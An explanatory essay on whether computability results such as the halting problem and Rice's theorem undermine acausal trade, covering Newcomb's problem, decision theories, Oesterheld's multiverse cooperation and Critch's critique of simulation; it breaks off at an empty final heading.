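# Do computability limits undermine acausal trade, or only its idealized form?

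## Acausal trade, prediction and the halting problem

Acausal trade is cooperation between agents with no causal contact, each acting on an expectation of what the other will do. The parties cannot exchange messages, inspect each other's goods or punish cheating, and in some versions neither can be sure that the other exists. Armstrong (2019), in *"Fully" acausal trade*, gives the simple case of a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, played against a copy of yourself in the next room or the next universe. He calls only the trade between universes "fully" acausal, because copies in adjoining rooms will interact after they have chosen.

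Acausal trade is an idea from decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. The two sides exchange no messages, so each must rely on its own prediction of the other. One objection is that computability theory, the study of what programs can and cannot compute, shows that no program can predict every program. Some people conclude that acausal trade is impossible, while others think the result rules out only an idealized version of it.

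### The prisoner's dilemma

Suppose each of two parties can pay 1 to give the other 3. They choose once, separately, without knowing the other's choice. Paying counts as cooperating and keeping the 1 as defecting.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | you 2, partner 2 | you −1, partner 3 |
| **You defect** | you 3, partner −1 | you 0, partner 0 |

Cooperating leaves you 1 worse off than defecting, whatever the partner does. You get 2 instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and −1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. The partner can reason the same way, and if you both act on this reasoning, you both get 0, although you could both have had 2 by cooperating.

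The units stand for whatever a party cares about, and the two parties may care about different things. In *Acausal normalcy*, Critch (2023) imagines one civilization that values animal welfare and another that values beautiful paperclips. The first could make some paperclips while the second raises some happy animals. Both gain if each values what it receives more than what it gives up.

People who deal with each other repeatedly can retaliate against a defection, and merchants who cheat risk their reputations. Parties who will never meet cannot rely on retaliation or reputation, so the one-shot game is the right model for them.

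### Newcomb's problem and four decision theories

In 1960 the physicist William Newcomb devised a puzzle in which a forecast takes the place of the second player. A being sets out two boxes. Box A holds $1,000, and box B holds either $1 million or nothing. You may take B alone or both boxes. The being has already forecast your choice with a predictor, a program that takes a description of an agent and outputs what the agent will do. The being put the million in B only if it forecast that you would take B alone.

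There is a good argument for each choice. The contents of the boxes are already fixed, so taking both always yields $1,000 more than taking only B. Yet people who take only B tend to leave with $1 million, while those who take both tend to leave with $1,000. *What does Newcomb's Paradox Teach us?* (Wolpert and Benford, 2010) reports that Newcomb would have taken only B because he saw no point in fighting a God-like being. The philosopher Robert Nozick, who wrote the first well-known analysis in 1969, observed that people divide almost evenly and that each half tends to think the other is being silly.

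Nozick asked for high accuracy and did not require perfection. The arithmetic in fact needs very little. Let *p* be the chance that the forecast is right, whichever choice you make. Then the average winnings are:

- B alone: 1,000,000*p*
- both boxes: 1,000*p* + 1,001,000(1 − *p*) = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000*p*

The two choices have the same expected value at *p* = 0.5005. At 75 per cent accuracy, taking B alone is worth $750,000 on average and taking both is worth $251,000. Commenters made this point in *Is Omega Impossible?*, a forum thread that began with someone doubting whether such a being could exist ("Omega" is the forum's name for it). One added a qualification that also matters for trade. If the being only asks people what they will do and believes them, it may beat chance because some people are honest, but the best response is to lie and take both boxes. So a good record is not enough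 to justify taking B alone. The forecast must also be one that would have been different if you had chosen differently.

Wolpert and Benford attribute the disagreement over Newcomb's problem to incompatible assumptions. People who take one box hold fixed the probability of each forecast given each choice, while people who take both treat the choice as independent of the forecast. The usual statement of the problem doesn't specify which assumption is correct.

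Four decision theories settle the matter in different ways:

- **Causal decision theory** recommends the act with the best expected effects. Your choice cannot affect boxes that the being has already filled, so a causal decision theorist takes both.
- **Evidential decision theory** recommends the act that you would be gladdest to learn you had performed. Learning that you took B alone would be good evidence of a million, so an evidential decision theorist takes B alone.
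- **Functional decision theory** treats a choice as the output of a decision procedure, which other things in the world, such as an accurate predictor, may also model or compute. Its followers ask which output would have the best results everywhere the procedure matters, and they take B alone.
- **Updateless decision theory** recommends choosing a whole policy, a plan for every observation you might make, by its expected value before you observe anything. The best policy takes B alone. An updateless agent will keep to it even if box B is transparent and the million is in plain view, since agents disposed to grab both boxes would have found B empty.

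In the prisoner's dilemma, a causal decision theorist always defects. Followers of the other three theories may cooperate if their partner's choice is connected closely enough with their own.

### From superrationality to acausal trade

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter tried to get twenty friends to cooperate through reasoning alone, in an experiment described in a June 1983 column reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter 1985). Each friend was to send him one letter, C (cooperate) or D (defect), which would serve as their move against all nineteen others. In each pairing, two cooperators earned $3 each, two defectors earned $1 each, and a defector paired with a cooperator earned $5 while the cooperator got nothing. Each friend would have earned $57 if everyone had cooperated and $19 if everyone had defected.

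Five of the first seven friends Hofstadter quotes defected. Sidney Nagel, who lost sleep over the decision, made the causal argument that his choice would not affect anybody else's, so he might as well treat the other answers as fixed.

Hofstadter thought his friends had missed a step in their reasoning. A schoolgirl in New Hampshire and a schoolboy in California will both get 39 when they divide 507 by 13, though neither influences the other. Likewise, if reasoning dictates an answer to the dilemma, all ideal reasoners in the same position will find it, so they will either all cooperate or all defect. They all do better if they cooperate. He called people who reason this way superrational. A forum post, *Hofstadter's Superrationality*, identifies this insight as the core of timeless decision theory, a forerunner of functional decision theory.

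The philosopher John Leslie (1991) reached a similar idea by imagining a double in another half of the universe who is bound to do whatever Leslie does. If Leslie wants a bird killed over there, he only has to throw a stone in the right way over here. He called this "quasi-causing" and said explicitly that it is not true causation, but he thought it just as good for guaranteeing that things get done.

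Gary Drescher, a computer scientist, developed this idea into a general account of choice. In *Good and Real* (2006), he treats the prisoner's dilemma as arguably reducible to Newcomb's problem. He gave a short version of the account in a 2009 talk, *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*. Suppose two players can each find the correct answer, and each knows that the other can too. Drescher reasoned that if one player cooperates, then cooperating is what correct solvers of the problem do, so the other player will cooperate too. He compared this with predicting somebody else's answer to a sum by doing the sum yourself.

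Drescher acknowledged a weak point in his argument, which assumes perfectly rational players who know that the others are perfectly rational too. He knew of no entirely satisfactory treatment of people with more limited rationality, but hoped that a weaker connection between their choices would still be enough for the argument to work.

By 2012 the idea had its present name and an entry in the wiki of the forum LessWrong. Fox (2012), in *Acausal trade*, describes agents who cooperate even though they cannot communicate, influence each other or be certain of each other's existence. This goes further than Hofstadter or Drescher did, because the parties need not be similar or want the same things, and an agent may have to estimate how likely it is that a suitable partner exists anywhere.

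In the most abstract version of acausal trade, the idealized form, the parties have unlimited computing power, choose the best program out of all possible programs, and predict each other exactly. For example, one agent might value time and another space, and either may find itself in a universe rich in the resource that only the other wants. If the best program for the agent that values time hands over spare space whenever its counterpart would hand over spare time, and vice versa, the two trade without ever meeting.

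Whether even a modest form of acausal trade would work is unsettled, for reasons unrelated to computability. As a commenter on the forum post *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade* pointed out, nobody has a formal decision theory free of serious flaws, so such trade can't be confidently derived from one. A convinced causal decision theorist will reject it however accurate the predictions are.

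### Programs and the halting problem

A program is a finite list of instructions that a machine can follow without judgement. A mathematical function assigns one output to each input, as addition assigns 12 to the pair 5 and 7. A function is computable if some program finishes with the right output for every input. Addition is computable, and so is nearly every function people use in daily life.

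Some programs never finish. Suppose a program checks the even numbers above 2 in order and stops when it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Mathematicians believe no such number exists, but they have not proved it, so nobody knows whether this short program would ever stop. Running it would settle the question only if it stopped, because even after a billion years without a result, it might still stop the next day.

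The halting problem is the question of whether a given program ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single program answers it correctly for all programs. His argument supposes that such a program exists and considers another that does the opposite of what the first predicts about it. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) states that any algorithm for the halting problem fails on infinitely many inputs, sometimes by never reaching a definite answer.

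The same paper states that an algorithm may still answer correctly for some inputs. For example, a program consisting of the single instruction "print 7" clearly stops. A time limit makes the question easy in principle, because running a program for a million steps shows whether it stops within a million steps. Every bounded agent, meaning one with limited time and memory for deciding, is under a time limit of this kind.

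An agent in an acausal trade may itself be a program, so predicting whether it will cooperate means predicting what a program will do. *Uncomputability and free will* (2012) uses the halting problem to show that no algorithm can predict the choices of every agent, because some agents would respond to a prediction about themselves by doing something else.

### Two readings of the objection

The impossibility results can be read strongly, as ruling out acausal trade altogether, or weakly, as ruling out only its idealized form and leaving open what bounded agents can do.

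A forum thread titled *Newcomb's paradox assumes the halting problem is decidable* applies the strong reading to the predictor in Newcomb's problem. The blogger thiagovscoelho (2026) makes a related claim, that Newcomb's problem is incoherent, but bases it on what the chooser can know. Someone who knows which choice is best, that she will make it, and that the predictor is accurate can work out what it predicted and act on that, so one of these conditions must be dropped. This puzzle about self-knowledge would arise even if every program halted.

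Heinen (2022), in *Universes Out of Sync*, argues that acausal trade is impossible. He is responding to a story by the blogger Scott Alexander in which artificial intelligences in separate universes simulate one another and negotiate with the simulations. Heinen says a perfect simulation would be a real universe, and since real universes cannot communicate, the simulator could learn nothing from it. If the simulation is imperfect, he says, small errors will grow until it no longer matches the original, and nobody will be able to detect the mismatch.

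The first half of this objection is weak. Universes in the story cannot communicate because no signal passes between them, but a host can inspect a simulation because it runs on the host's own machines. The second half is better, since it counts against any trade that depends on tracking another universe in detail over a long time, but not against a trade that needs only a reasonable guess about one decision.

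Several replies in the forum thread amount to the weak reading. One commenter noted that the halting problem concerns an algorithm that predicts all algorithms, while Newcomb's problem requires predicting only one agent. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson makes the same point about people in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013). He argues that self-reference may prevent an agent from knowing its own choice in advance, but it cannot prevent Alice from predicting Bob, especially if she keeps her prediction sealed until he has acted.

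If two agents each try to predict the other by fully simulating it, the simulations never finish, because a simulation of B includes B's simulation of A, which includes A's simulation of B, and so on. Critch accepts this but denies that acausal trade requires mutual simulation. Each party can instead write an argument or a formal proof about the other, and such arguments can be completed in a finite number of steps.

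Even on the weak reading, computability limits are a substantial problem for acausal trade. If both sides have unlimited computing power and can revise their programs to outwit each other, then, as one participant in the thread complained, each improvement by one side calls for another by the other, forever. Trade cannot depend on exactly predicting every conceivable partner, because no program can do that.

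A theorem can defeat a proposed trade only by contradicting one of its premises. Judging the objection therefore means listing those premises, stating what the impossibility results prove and about which programs, and checking whether each premise could still be true if no program can predict every program.

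## Writing a proposed trade down as premises

In the prisoner's dilemma set out above, each party can pay 1 to give the other 3. Suppose the other party lives in a universe you will never reach. For paying to make sense, six things have to be true:

1. Existence: a partner probably exists.
2. Values: each of you can work out what the other values.
3. Dependence: your two choices depend on each other.
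4. Knowledge: each of you can know that they do.
5. Reasons: each of you counts this dependence as a reason to act.
6. Means: each of you can do something the other values at a tolerable cost.

*Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) gives a similar list of conditions for cooperation with beings in distant parts of the universe. A collaborator must care about the state of the world, not only its own actions or state of mind, and must care about regions where other cooperators live. Those others must be able to infer its values and have the power to serve them, and everyone must end up better off than if nobody had cooperated. These conditions cover values and means. Oesterheld discusses existence, dependence and the choice of decision theory separately.

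### What the premises claim

The means premise can fail even when the other premises hold. Oesterheld imagines the Namuhs, an intelligent species with advanced decision theory who are more inclined than we are to think about problems of this kind. They care only about Namuhs, and their bodies need slightly different laws of physics, so no Namuh could live in our universe. Even if you were certain that they reason as you do, you would have nothing to offer them.

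Dependence is a matter of degree, measured here by *d*, the probability that your partner cooperates if you do, minus the probability that it cooperates if you do not. *d* is 1 for an exact copy of you that decides by fixed rules in identical circumstances, and 0 for a partner whose choice is unrelated to yours. How large *d* must be for cooperation to be worthwhile depends on the payoffs.

The probabilities in *d* are degrees of belief. Oesterheld notes that if you watched two similar agents repeatedly make the same choice, you would see no correlation, because neither choice would vary. So *d* describes the beliefs of someone who does not yet know what either party will do, and it can disappear once that person finds out.

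In one of his examples, you are about to post your C in a twenty-player game when a postal worker, whose forecasts are practically flawless, tells you that eighteen of the other nineteen players will defect. Your own choice had been evidence about theirs, but the forecast is much better evidence, so *d* drops to about zero. Every player hears a similar forecast, so almost everybody defects. They would have done better to commit to cooperating before they heard it, as updateless decision theory recommends. The same problem can arise in any trade that relies on prediction, since a party that learns its partner's move before choosing its own may have no reason left to cooperate.

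Knowledge is a separate premise because two agents can be alike without being able to tell. Two programs might give the same answer to every question even though neither can establish this. An onlooker who knew that their answers always matched would assign them a high *d*, but the programs could not act on it. An impossibility result might therefore stop two agents from knowing about the dependence between them without removing it.

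Decision theorists disagree most about the reasons premise. In a survey of philosophers that Oesterheld cites, about 30 per cent would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem and about 20 per cent would take only one. He thinks the arguments against causal decision theory are much stronger than those for it, but he does not rely on any particular alternative, because this kind of cooperation works under most of them. He does not expect an experiment to settle the dispute, because if you cooperate with an exact copy and you both win money, a causal decision theorist will say that the copy would have cooperated anyway and that you should have defected.

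Even people who reject causal decision theory do not treat every dependence as a reason to act. Suppose that people who chew gum die of throat abscesses far more often than people who don't, and that researchers trace both the chewing and the abscesses to a gene. Among people with the gene, 89 per cent of chewers and 99 per cent of non-chewers die. Among people without it, the figures are 8 and 11 per cent. Chewing is evidence that you have the gene, but it lowers your risk of death whether or not you have it, so most people intuitively think you should chew.

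Oesterheld argues that dependence can be a reason to cooperate even if it is no reason to avoid gum, because the two kinds of dependence differ. The gene causes the chewing, whereas cooperators are linked by a logical correlation, which comes from computing the same or a similar thing. Someone who writes down the reasons premise should therefore say which kind of dependence is meant to count.

### The idealized trade

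In the earlier example of an idealized trade, let T be the agent that values time and S the agent that values space. Let *U*(*p*, *q*) be T's expected value if T runs program *p* and S runs program *q*. T wants the *p* that maximizes *U*. If *q* were fixed and its behavior did not depend on *p*, the best *p* would never give away anything T could use. But each program examines the other and gives only if the other would.

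Exact prediction is supposed to produce the dependence here. Each party determines what the other's program does and acts accordingly, so *d* = 1. The dependence premise is then that each party has a predictor that is always right about the other. The knowledge premise is stronger still, because to know that it has picked the best program, T must know how that program and every alternative would fare against S. Both premises are claims about what programs can work out about programs, which is the subject of computability theory.

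Oesterheld uses "acausal trade" only for schemes like this one, in which the agents model each other instead of being similar. The usual policy is to cooperate if and only if the other agent cooperates. He regards it as a way to create a correlation where there was none, and he considers the infinite loop of mutual prediction its main technical difficulty. The loop does not arise if one agent can observe what the other does, because then only the observed agent needs a model.

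### A trade between near-copies

Oesterheld's version of Hofstadter's game has twenty players. Sending C gives each of the other nineteen players $2, and sending D gives the sender $5. Each player gets $38 if everyone cooperates and $5 if everyone defects. A lone defector gets $43.

Now suppose the other nineteen are exact copies of you in exactly the same situation. You will all send the same letter, so you can't get $43, and the choice is between $38 and $5. Next, suppose the copies differ a little: one has forgotten a childhood memory, another is better at basketball, and a third received the instructions in a different font. You can no longer be certain that they will all choose as you do, but it is still very likely, because none of these differences affects the reasoning.

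The dependence in this trade comes from a shared decision procedure, so no player has to simulate another or examine another's program. As with Drescher's sum, working out your own answer tells you what the others will probably answer. The knowledge premise requires a reason to believe that the others are near-copies, rather than a predictor for arbitrary agents. In the thought experiment, the organizer's letter provides that reason.

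The values premise is easy to satisfy between near-copies, but some near-copies have nothing to trade. If you and your copy both want to save whales, wherever the whales are, you already have the same goal. The players in the game have something to trade because each cares only about her own bank account.

Near-copies may also be able to cooperate without accepting non-causal reasoning. Suppose a causal decision theorist learns this morning that somebody will copy her tonight and make her and the copies play tomorrow. She has reason to commit to cooperating today, because every copy will inherit the commitment and all the players would otherwise defect. Oesterheld points out that this works only if the copying has yet to happen, so it gives her no reason to cooperate with agents who resemble her for some other reason.

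### A trade with strangers

Oesterheld's own proposal concerns strangers whose existence you can only infer. Suppose you care only about reducing involuntary suffering, and little of it is left where you live. Reducing it further would be worth 1 unit to you and others who share your goal. The same effort could create a happy society that makes art and does science, worth 100 units to agents elsewhere who value such things. In another part of the universe, an agent who cares about art has already filled her world with it. Many beings there are suffering, and she could help them without setting back her own goals much. You would both gain if each helped the other's cause, though neither would ever find out what the other had done.

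The dependence comes from similar reasoning. You and the art lover have different goals and options, but you both face the question of whether to serve other agents' values when you can do so at little loss to your own. If your reasoning leads you to say yes, agents who reason similarly about such questions are more likely to say yes too. Oesterheld argues that values and decision theories vary independently, so an agent may reason as you do and want something different.

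He argues that the number of agents makes up for the weakness of each connection. Suppose that 99.99 per cent of all agents have no correlation with you on this question, but that a billion agents remain, and your cooperating makes each of them 1 per cent more likely to cooperate. You can then expect 10 million more cooperators if you cooperate than if you do not.

The agents you help do not need to be the ones who help you. Oesterheld shows this with a simplified case in which *n* agents are perfectly correlated, so they all make the same choice. Each can either gain *b* units for its own values or give *c* units to each of *k* agents picked at random. If everyone keeps the benefit, you get *b*. If everyone gives, each of the *n* agents has a *k*/*n* chance of picking you, so you can expect *n* × (*k*/*n*) × *c* = *kc*. Giving is better whenever *kc* is greater than *b*. This result does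 not depend on the number of defectors elsewhere or on any record of who has helped whom.

The case is simplified because everyone faces the same choice. When choices differ, it becomes hard to say which of your acts goes with which of theirs. Oesterheld's example has three players with similar decision procedures who can send one another cake but cannot talk:

| | Tastes | Starts with | One possible outcome |
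|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry | 1 strawberry, 1 vanilla | 1 strawberry, 2 vanilla |
| Player 2 | likes strawberry four times as much as vanilla | 3 vanilla | 1 strawberry |
| Player 3 | likes both equally | 1 strawberry | 2 vanilla |

Everyone prefers this outcome to the starting position, but infinitely many other divisions would also leave everyone better off. Similar reasoning alone does not determine how much vanilla cake player 1 should expect in return for sending player 2 some strawberry. Oesterheld proposes that all cooperators maximize the same weighted sum of everyone's utilities, so that their choices to adopt this policy are correlated even though their individual acts differ.

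The premise that other civilizations exist rests on cosmology. Nobody has found extraterrestrial life, but Oesterheld thinks the universe probably extends far beyond the part we can observe. He quotes the physicist Max Tegmark, who in 2003 called a spatially infinite universe the simplest and most popular model. He also argues that people who are unsure should mostly plan for the case where other civilizations exist. Even if you put the chance at only 50 per cent, your choice matters much more in that case, because many more agents are then correlated with you. He concedes that this argument does not suit all values, since someone who wants to raise average welfare has more influence in a small universe.

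Oesterheld accepts that we cannot expect a precise account of what distant civilizations want. He replies that most people cannot describe their own values in detail either, yet they manage to help one another. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky raises a harder worry, that human values are fragile. He thinks a mind with almost all of them except the dislike of boredom might replay a single perfected experience until the end of time. Oesterheld thinks Yudkowsky overstates this, and that trading with a whole population leaves more room for error. A gift that doesn't suit one species will suit another if the values of evolved beings lie close together, but it will benefit nobody if those values form small clusters with wide gaps between them.

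The Center on Long-Term Risk, which published Oesterheld's paper, lists later work in its *Overview* under the proposal's newer name, evidential cooperation in large worlds. The Center says the subject is not currently one of its research priorities.

The three proposals fill in the six premises differently:

| Premise | Idealized trade | Near-copies | Strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | Inferred by surveying possible agents | Known | Inferred from cosmology |
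| Values | Worked out exactly | Much like one's own | Estimated for a population |
| Dependence | Exact prediction | Shared decision procedure | General similarity |
| Knowledge | Each can establish what the other's program does | Each knows that the other is a near-copy | Each thinks it likely that some others reason alike |
| Reasons | Non-causal decision theory | Non-causal decision theory, or a commitment made before the copying | Non-causal decision theory |
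| Means | Giving up a resource one has in plenty | Paying into another's account | Serving other values where that is cheap |

### Critch's case against simulation

None of the six premises mentions simulation, but many stories about acausal trade treat it as the mechanism. Critch wrote *Acausal normalcy* partly to refute those stories. They usually have humanity and an alien civilization negotiate through nested simulations of each other. Critch objects that this is a wasteful way to reach an agreement, because a computer that simulates every level will run out of memory, whereas one argument can refer to another without spelling it out in full.

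He illustrates this with Payor's lemma, a result in logic. Suppose each of two parties cooperates if it can prove that a proof of their mutual cooperation would be enough to make them both cooperate. It follows in six lines of logic that both cooperate, without either party running the other. Critch thinks people do something very roughly similar when they ask whether a moral norm would survive everyone's reflecting on whether to support it.

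Critch also thinks that trading with one partner at a time is inefficient, and that it would be better to work out what civilizations in general value and produce that, since many of them would then reward you at once. Much like Oesterheld's proposal, this changes the values premise from a claim about one partner to a claim about a population. Critch guesses that respect for boundaries is widely shared, including the norm that alien civilizations should obtain our consent before visiting Earth.

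A reviewer of the post agreed that in practice acausal trade would usually run on abstract reasoning, and that simulation is a convenient toy model. The reviewer was not convinced that formal proofs are the right replacement, because searching for proofs is intractable and nobody knows how to extend the results naturally far beyond simple programs playing the prisoner's dilemma. The reviewer was also unsure that human moral thought is a good guide to what others value. For example, most civilizations might hate logarithmic spirals for some reason we have not discovered.

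If Critch is right, an argument that nested simulations never finish counts against only one way of satisfying the dependence and knowledge premises. A critic would also have to show that proofs, shared procedures and general similarity cannot satisfy them.

### Perfect prediction in the definition

Definitions of acausal trade often mistakenly include perfect mutual prediction, which only the idealized form requires. Under such a definition, there are no acausal traders, because no program can predict every program. But players who cooperate with near-copies do not claim to predict anyone perfectly, and Oesterheld's argument needs only a slight change in the probabilities.

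Even against the idealized trade, the refutation has a gap, because it generalizes from particular agents to every program. A commenter found the same gap in the objection to Newcomb's problem. A critic has to close the gap, for instance by pointing out that the parties are supposed to compare all programs before choosing one.

"I can predict my partner" is too vague for a theorem to contradict. It needs to specify which agents the predictor must handle, how often it must be right, and how much time and memory it has compared with the agents it predicts. It should also specify whether the partner can learn the prediction before acting. For the three proposals, the prediction each party relies on might then read:

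- Idealized trade: for every program my partner or I might run, I can determine exactly what it will do.
- Near-copies: my partner is using almost the same procedure as I am, so it will probably reach the conclusion I reach.
- Strangers: if I cooperate, agents who reason somewhat as I do are slightly more likely to cooperate.

Defenders of acausal trade can also blur these claims. The case for cooperating with a copy is persuasive because the copy reasons as you do, so it doesn't support the idea that a powerful enough mind could make a deal with any other mind it can imagine. Someone who answers an objection to the idealized trade by talking about copies is defending a different trade with different premises.

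## Stating exactly what the impossibility results prove

The claim that no program can predict every program is too vague to use as a test of idealized acausal trade, because it doesn't specify whether the predictor must always answer. It also leaves open whether one program defeats all predictors or each predictor fails on a program specific to it.

In the proofs below, an agent is a program that outputs "cooperate" or "defect", and a predictor reads the agent's program text and everything the agent reads.

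### Defeating a given predictor

Suppose somebody hands you a predictor P that always gives an answer. You can then write a program G, the diagonal program for P, with three instructions:

1. Run P on the text of G.
2. If P forecasts that G will cooperate, defect.
3. If P forecasts that G will defect, cooperate.

P always answers, so G always gets past the first instruction and then makes the move that P did not forecast. So P is wrong about G. The argument does not depend on how P works, so every predictor that always answers is wrong about at least one program.

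G has to contain or obtain its own text, which can look like cheating. The proof in *Uncomputability and free will* gets around this by making the text an input. Its agent receives the text of some program, runs the predictor to find out what that program would do if it received its own text, and outputs the opposite. You can then give the agent its own text. The word "diagonal" comes from laying out the forecasts in a table, such as this one with made-up entries:

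| P's forecast for | given text 1 | given text 2 | given text 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Program 1** | **cooperate** | defect | defect |
| **Program 2** | cooperate | **cooperate** | defect |
| **Program 3** | defect | cooperate | **defect** |

The agent does the opposite of the bold entries, so it defects on texts 1 and 2 and cooperates on text 3. The agent is also a program, so it has its own row further down the table. P forecasts one move and the agent makes the other where that row meets the column for the agent's own text.

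Any computer can copy a text and reverse an answer, so every part of G except P is easy to build. *Undecidability everywhere?* therefore concludes that P, the universal predictor, is the part that cannot exist.

The proof assumes that P always answers. If P can run forever without answering, G may wait forever at its first instruction, and P has made no false prediction. A predictor that runs the agent and reports what it does is easy to write and never wrong. It answers correctly for every agent that eventually decides, but it never answers for an agent that doesn't, and at no point can you tell whether the agent is stuck or just slow. So no predictor can both answer for every program and be right whenever it answers, though either is possible alone.

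### Which program defeats which predictor

The proof shows that for every predictor there is a program it fails to predict correctly. It does not show that any one program can defeat every predictor, and for a single decision no program can. If one predictor always outputs "cooperate" and another always outputs "defect", one of them is right whichever the program chooses.

Those two predictors are useless, but a useful one can also be right about G. Because P always answers, G always finishes, so anyone with enough time can run G and see what it does. You could also repair P by adding a line that gives the correct answer for G. The repaired predictor would get its own diagonal program wrong, and so would every later version. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) proves similar results about devices that draw conclusions about the world. For any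 given device, there is some function it cannot infer, but a second device may be able to infer that function.

A single program can defeat all predictors only if they must predict its behavior on infinitely many inputs. One such program is a universal program, which runs any program it is given. No predictor can correctly predict, for each input, whether the universal program will halt, because that would solve the halting problem. But different predictors may fail on different inputs.

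The parties to an idealized trade have unlimited computing power, but even if this makes them more powerful than any program, none of them can predict every partner as powerful as itself. *Uncomputability and free will* considers machines with an oracle, a hypothetical component that solves any instance of the halting problem in one step. Such a machine could predict every ordinary program, but the same diagonal argument shows that no machine with the oracle can predict all the others. *Constraints on physical reality* likewise finds that its limits hold for devices more powerful than any program, and even in a universe with finitely many possible states.

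The limit is weaker for a predictor that may make mistakes, but it still applies. *A Turing test for free will* (Lloyd, 2013) models decision-makers as programs and reports that any given algorithm for forecasting their decisions must fail some fraction of the time. Better algorithms can reduce that fraction. Lloyd adds that nobody can determine in advance exactly which decisions are predictable.

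### Rice's theorem and the sorting of partners

The diagonal program does the opposite of what its predictor outputs. The difficulty would remain even if no trading partner behaved this way, because of a theorem that Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation.

Rice's theorem concerns properties that depend only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, not on how the program is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether that program has it. The theorem applies to "cooperates when it meets me" because that property depends only on a program's behaviour, and some programs have it while others don't.

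To see why, suppose you had a test that always told you correctly whether an agent cooperates with you. Take any program M whose halting you would like to know about, and write an agent with two instructions:

1. Run M and ignore its output.
2. Cooperate.

The agent cooperates if M stops and never does anything if M runs forever. You could therefore use your test to find out whether M stops, and you could do the same for every other program. Turing proved that no test can do this for every program, so your test cannot exist. The argument holds even though the agent might run forever, because you only give its text to the test and never run it.

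*Uncomputability and free will* attempts a similar proof, but its agent is faulty. The agent is supposed to output 0 if M halts and 1 if M does not. In general, no program can do the second part, because it would have to determine that M will never halt. The two-instruction agent gives the same conclusion without having to determine this.

The only move this agent can ever make is to cooperate, so the only difficulty is knowing whether it will ever move. No universal test for cooperation can therefore work, even if every partner is an agent like this one, which never defects but might compute without limit.

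The theorem still allows a trader many tests that are less than universal. The trader can check a program's text, for instance whether it is identical to its own. It can also require a partner written in a restricted form that makes its behaviour easy to establish, or accept only partners whose cooperation it can prove. Such tests never accept a defector, but they reject some programs that would have cooperated, so the trader misses some trades. The theorem also doesn't cover the property "cooperates within a million steps", because two programs with the same outputs can differ in speed.

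Rice's theorem bears on the knowledge premise because it implies that no program can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they always behave alike. Two agents whose choices always match may therefore have no general method for finding this out. If their source code is identical, comparing it is enough to show that they match.

### Predicting agents who have a deadline

Real agents cannot deliberate forever, so Lloyd also considers deciders that must answer within T steps, where T grows with the length of the decider's description and of the problem. Not answering by the deadline counts as a "no". His example is a dog that must fight if it has not decided to flee in time. In a trade, not answering in time could count as defection.

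If an agent must decide within T steps, running it until the deadline settles what it does, but Lloyd shows that no general method can always find this out within T steps. He uses an argument that Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965, the source of the time hierarchy theorem.

Suppose a program F could compute, within time T, the answer of every time-limited decider on every problem. Then we could write a decider D that takes a program's text, uses F to find what that program answers when given its own text, and outputs the opposite. Reversing an answer takes almost no time, so D also meets the deadline, and F must be right about it. But when D is given its own text, it outputs the opposite of the answer F computes for it, which is a contradiction. So F cannot be that fast.

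Copying the text and reversing the answer take a few steps, so the argument rules out only methods that finish early enough to leave time for those steps. The gap between running an agent and predicting it can be small. Lloyd cites an upper limit of roughly T² steps for the contrary decider. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* gives a much tighter figure. A single program can simulate every program that takes *n*² steps on inputs of length *n*, using only about *n*^2.0001 steps. The theorem rules out simulating them all in significantly fewer than *n*² steps.

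In places, Lloyd claims more than his proof shows. He writes that anyone predicting our decisions must on average use at least as much computational effort as we do. But the proof shows only that a general method of prediction must sometimes take longer than the decider, and it doesn't cover averages. A program that counts to a billion and then cooperates takes a billion steps to run, yet anyone who reads its code can see at once what it will do. Lloyd's own example of an easily predicted decider is a thermostat, which has two internal states and no way of modelling itself.

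Whether shortcuts are rare among programs in general is an open question. Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, conjecture that a universal machine, which can reproduce the output of any program, will reproduce most programs by some form of step-by-step simulation. They prove several related results but cannot settle the conjecture, partly because it is hard to formulate. They note that which programs have to be simulated in full may depend on the universal machine. Diagonal programs are similar, since the hard case depends on the predictor.

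The theorem also does not apply to a fixed, finite list of partners. Someone could run them all beforehand and store their decisions in a table, and looking up a decision may take far less time than the partner takes to make it. A predictor that uses the table still has a diagonal program, but that program is not on the list.

### When each agent runs the other

Counting steps is enough to show the regress in mutual simulation, without any undecidable problem. Suppose agent A runs B to the end and then chooses, while B does the same with A. Let *a* and *b* be the number of steps each takes. A must carry out every step of B and at least one more to make its choice, so *a* ≥ *b* + 1. In the same way, *b* ≥ *a* + 1. Together these give *a* ≥ *a* + 2, which is false for every finite number, so the two agents cannot both finish.

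Two agents that must each finish simulating the other before choosing will never choose, even if both are eager to cooperate. For instance, let each agent's program be "run the other and copy its move". It would be consistent for both to cooperate or for both to defect, but neither agent ever makes a move. A faster computer does not help, because the simulation would take infinitely many steps.

The argument assumes that each agent simulates the other step by step to the end. If B decides without running A, A can run B and finish. If an agent stops its simulation early, or reasons about its partner's code without running it, *a* no longer has to exceed *b*.

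A more general result applies to computers as physical systems, whatever method they use. *On the computational capabilities of physical systems part II* proves that no physical computer is predictable to itself, since a computer cannot output the opposite of its own output. It also proves that, among fully distinguishable computers, prediction in the paper's sense never forms a loop. For example, if A can predict B, B cannot predict A. *On the computational capabilities of physical systems part I* concludes that two scientists cannot both be infallible about the universe, even if the universe is finite and free of chaos.

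The theorem seems to count directly against the idealized trade, in which both parties are infallible about each other, but only if the two parties are distinguishable. Two devices are distinguishable if, however you set up one, you can still set up the other in any way you like. *Constraints on physical reality* observes that no device is distinguishable from itself. Exact copies that always start in the same state also fail the condition, because fixing the state of one fixes the state of the other. The theorem therefore does not cover trade between such copies.

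### Scriven's unpredictable agent

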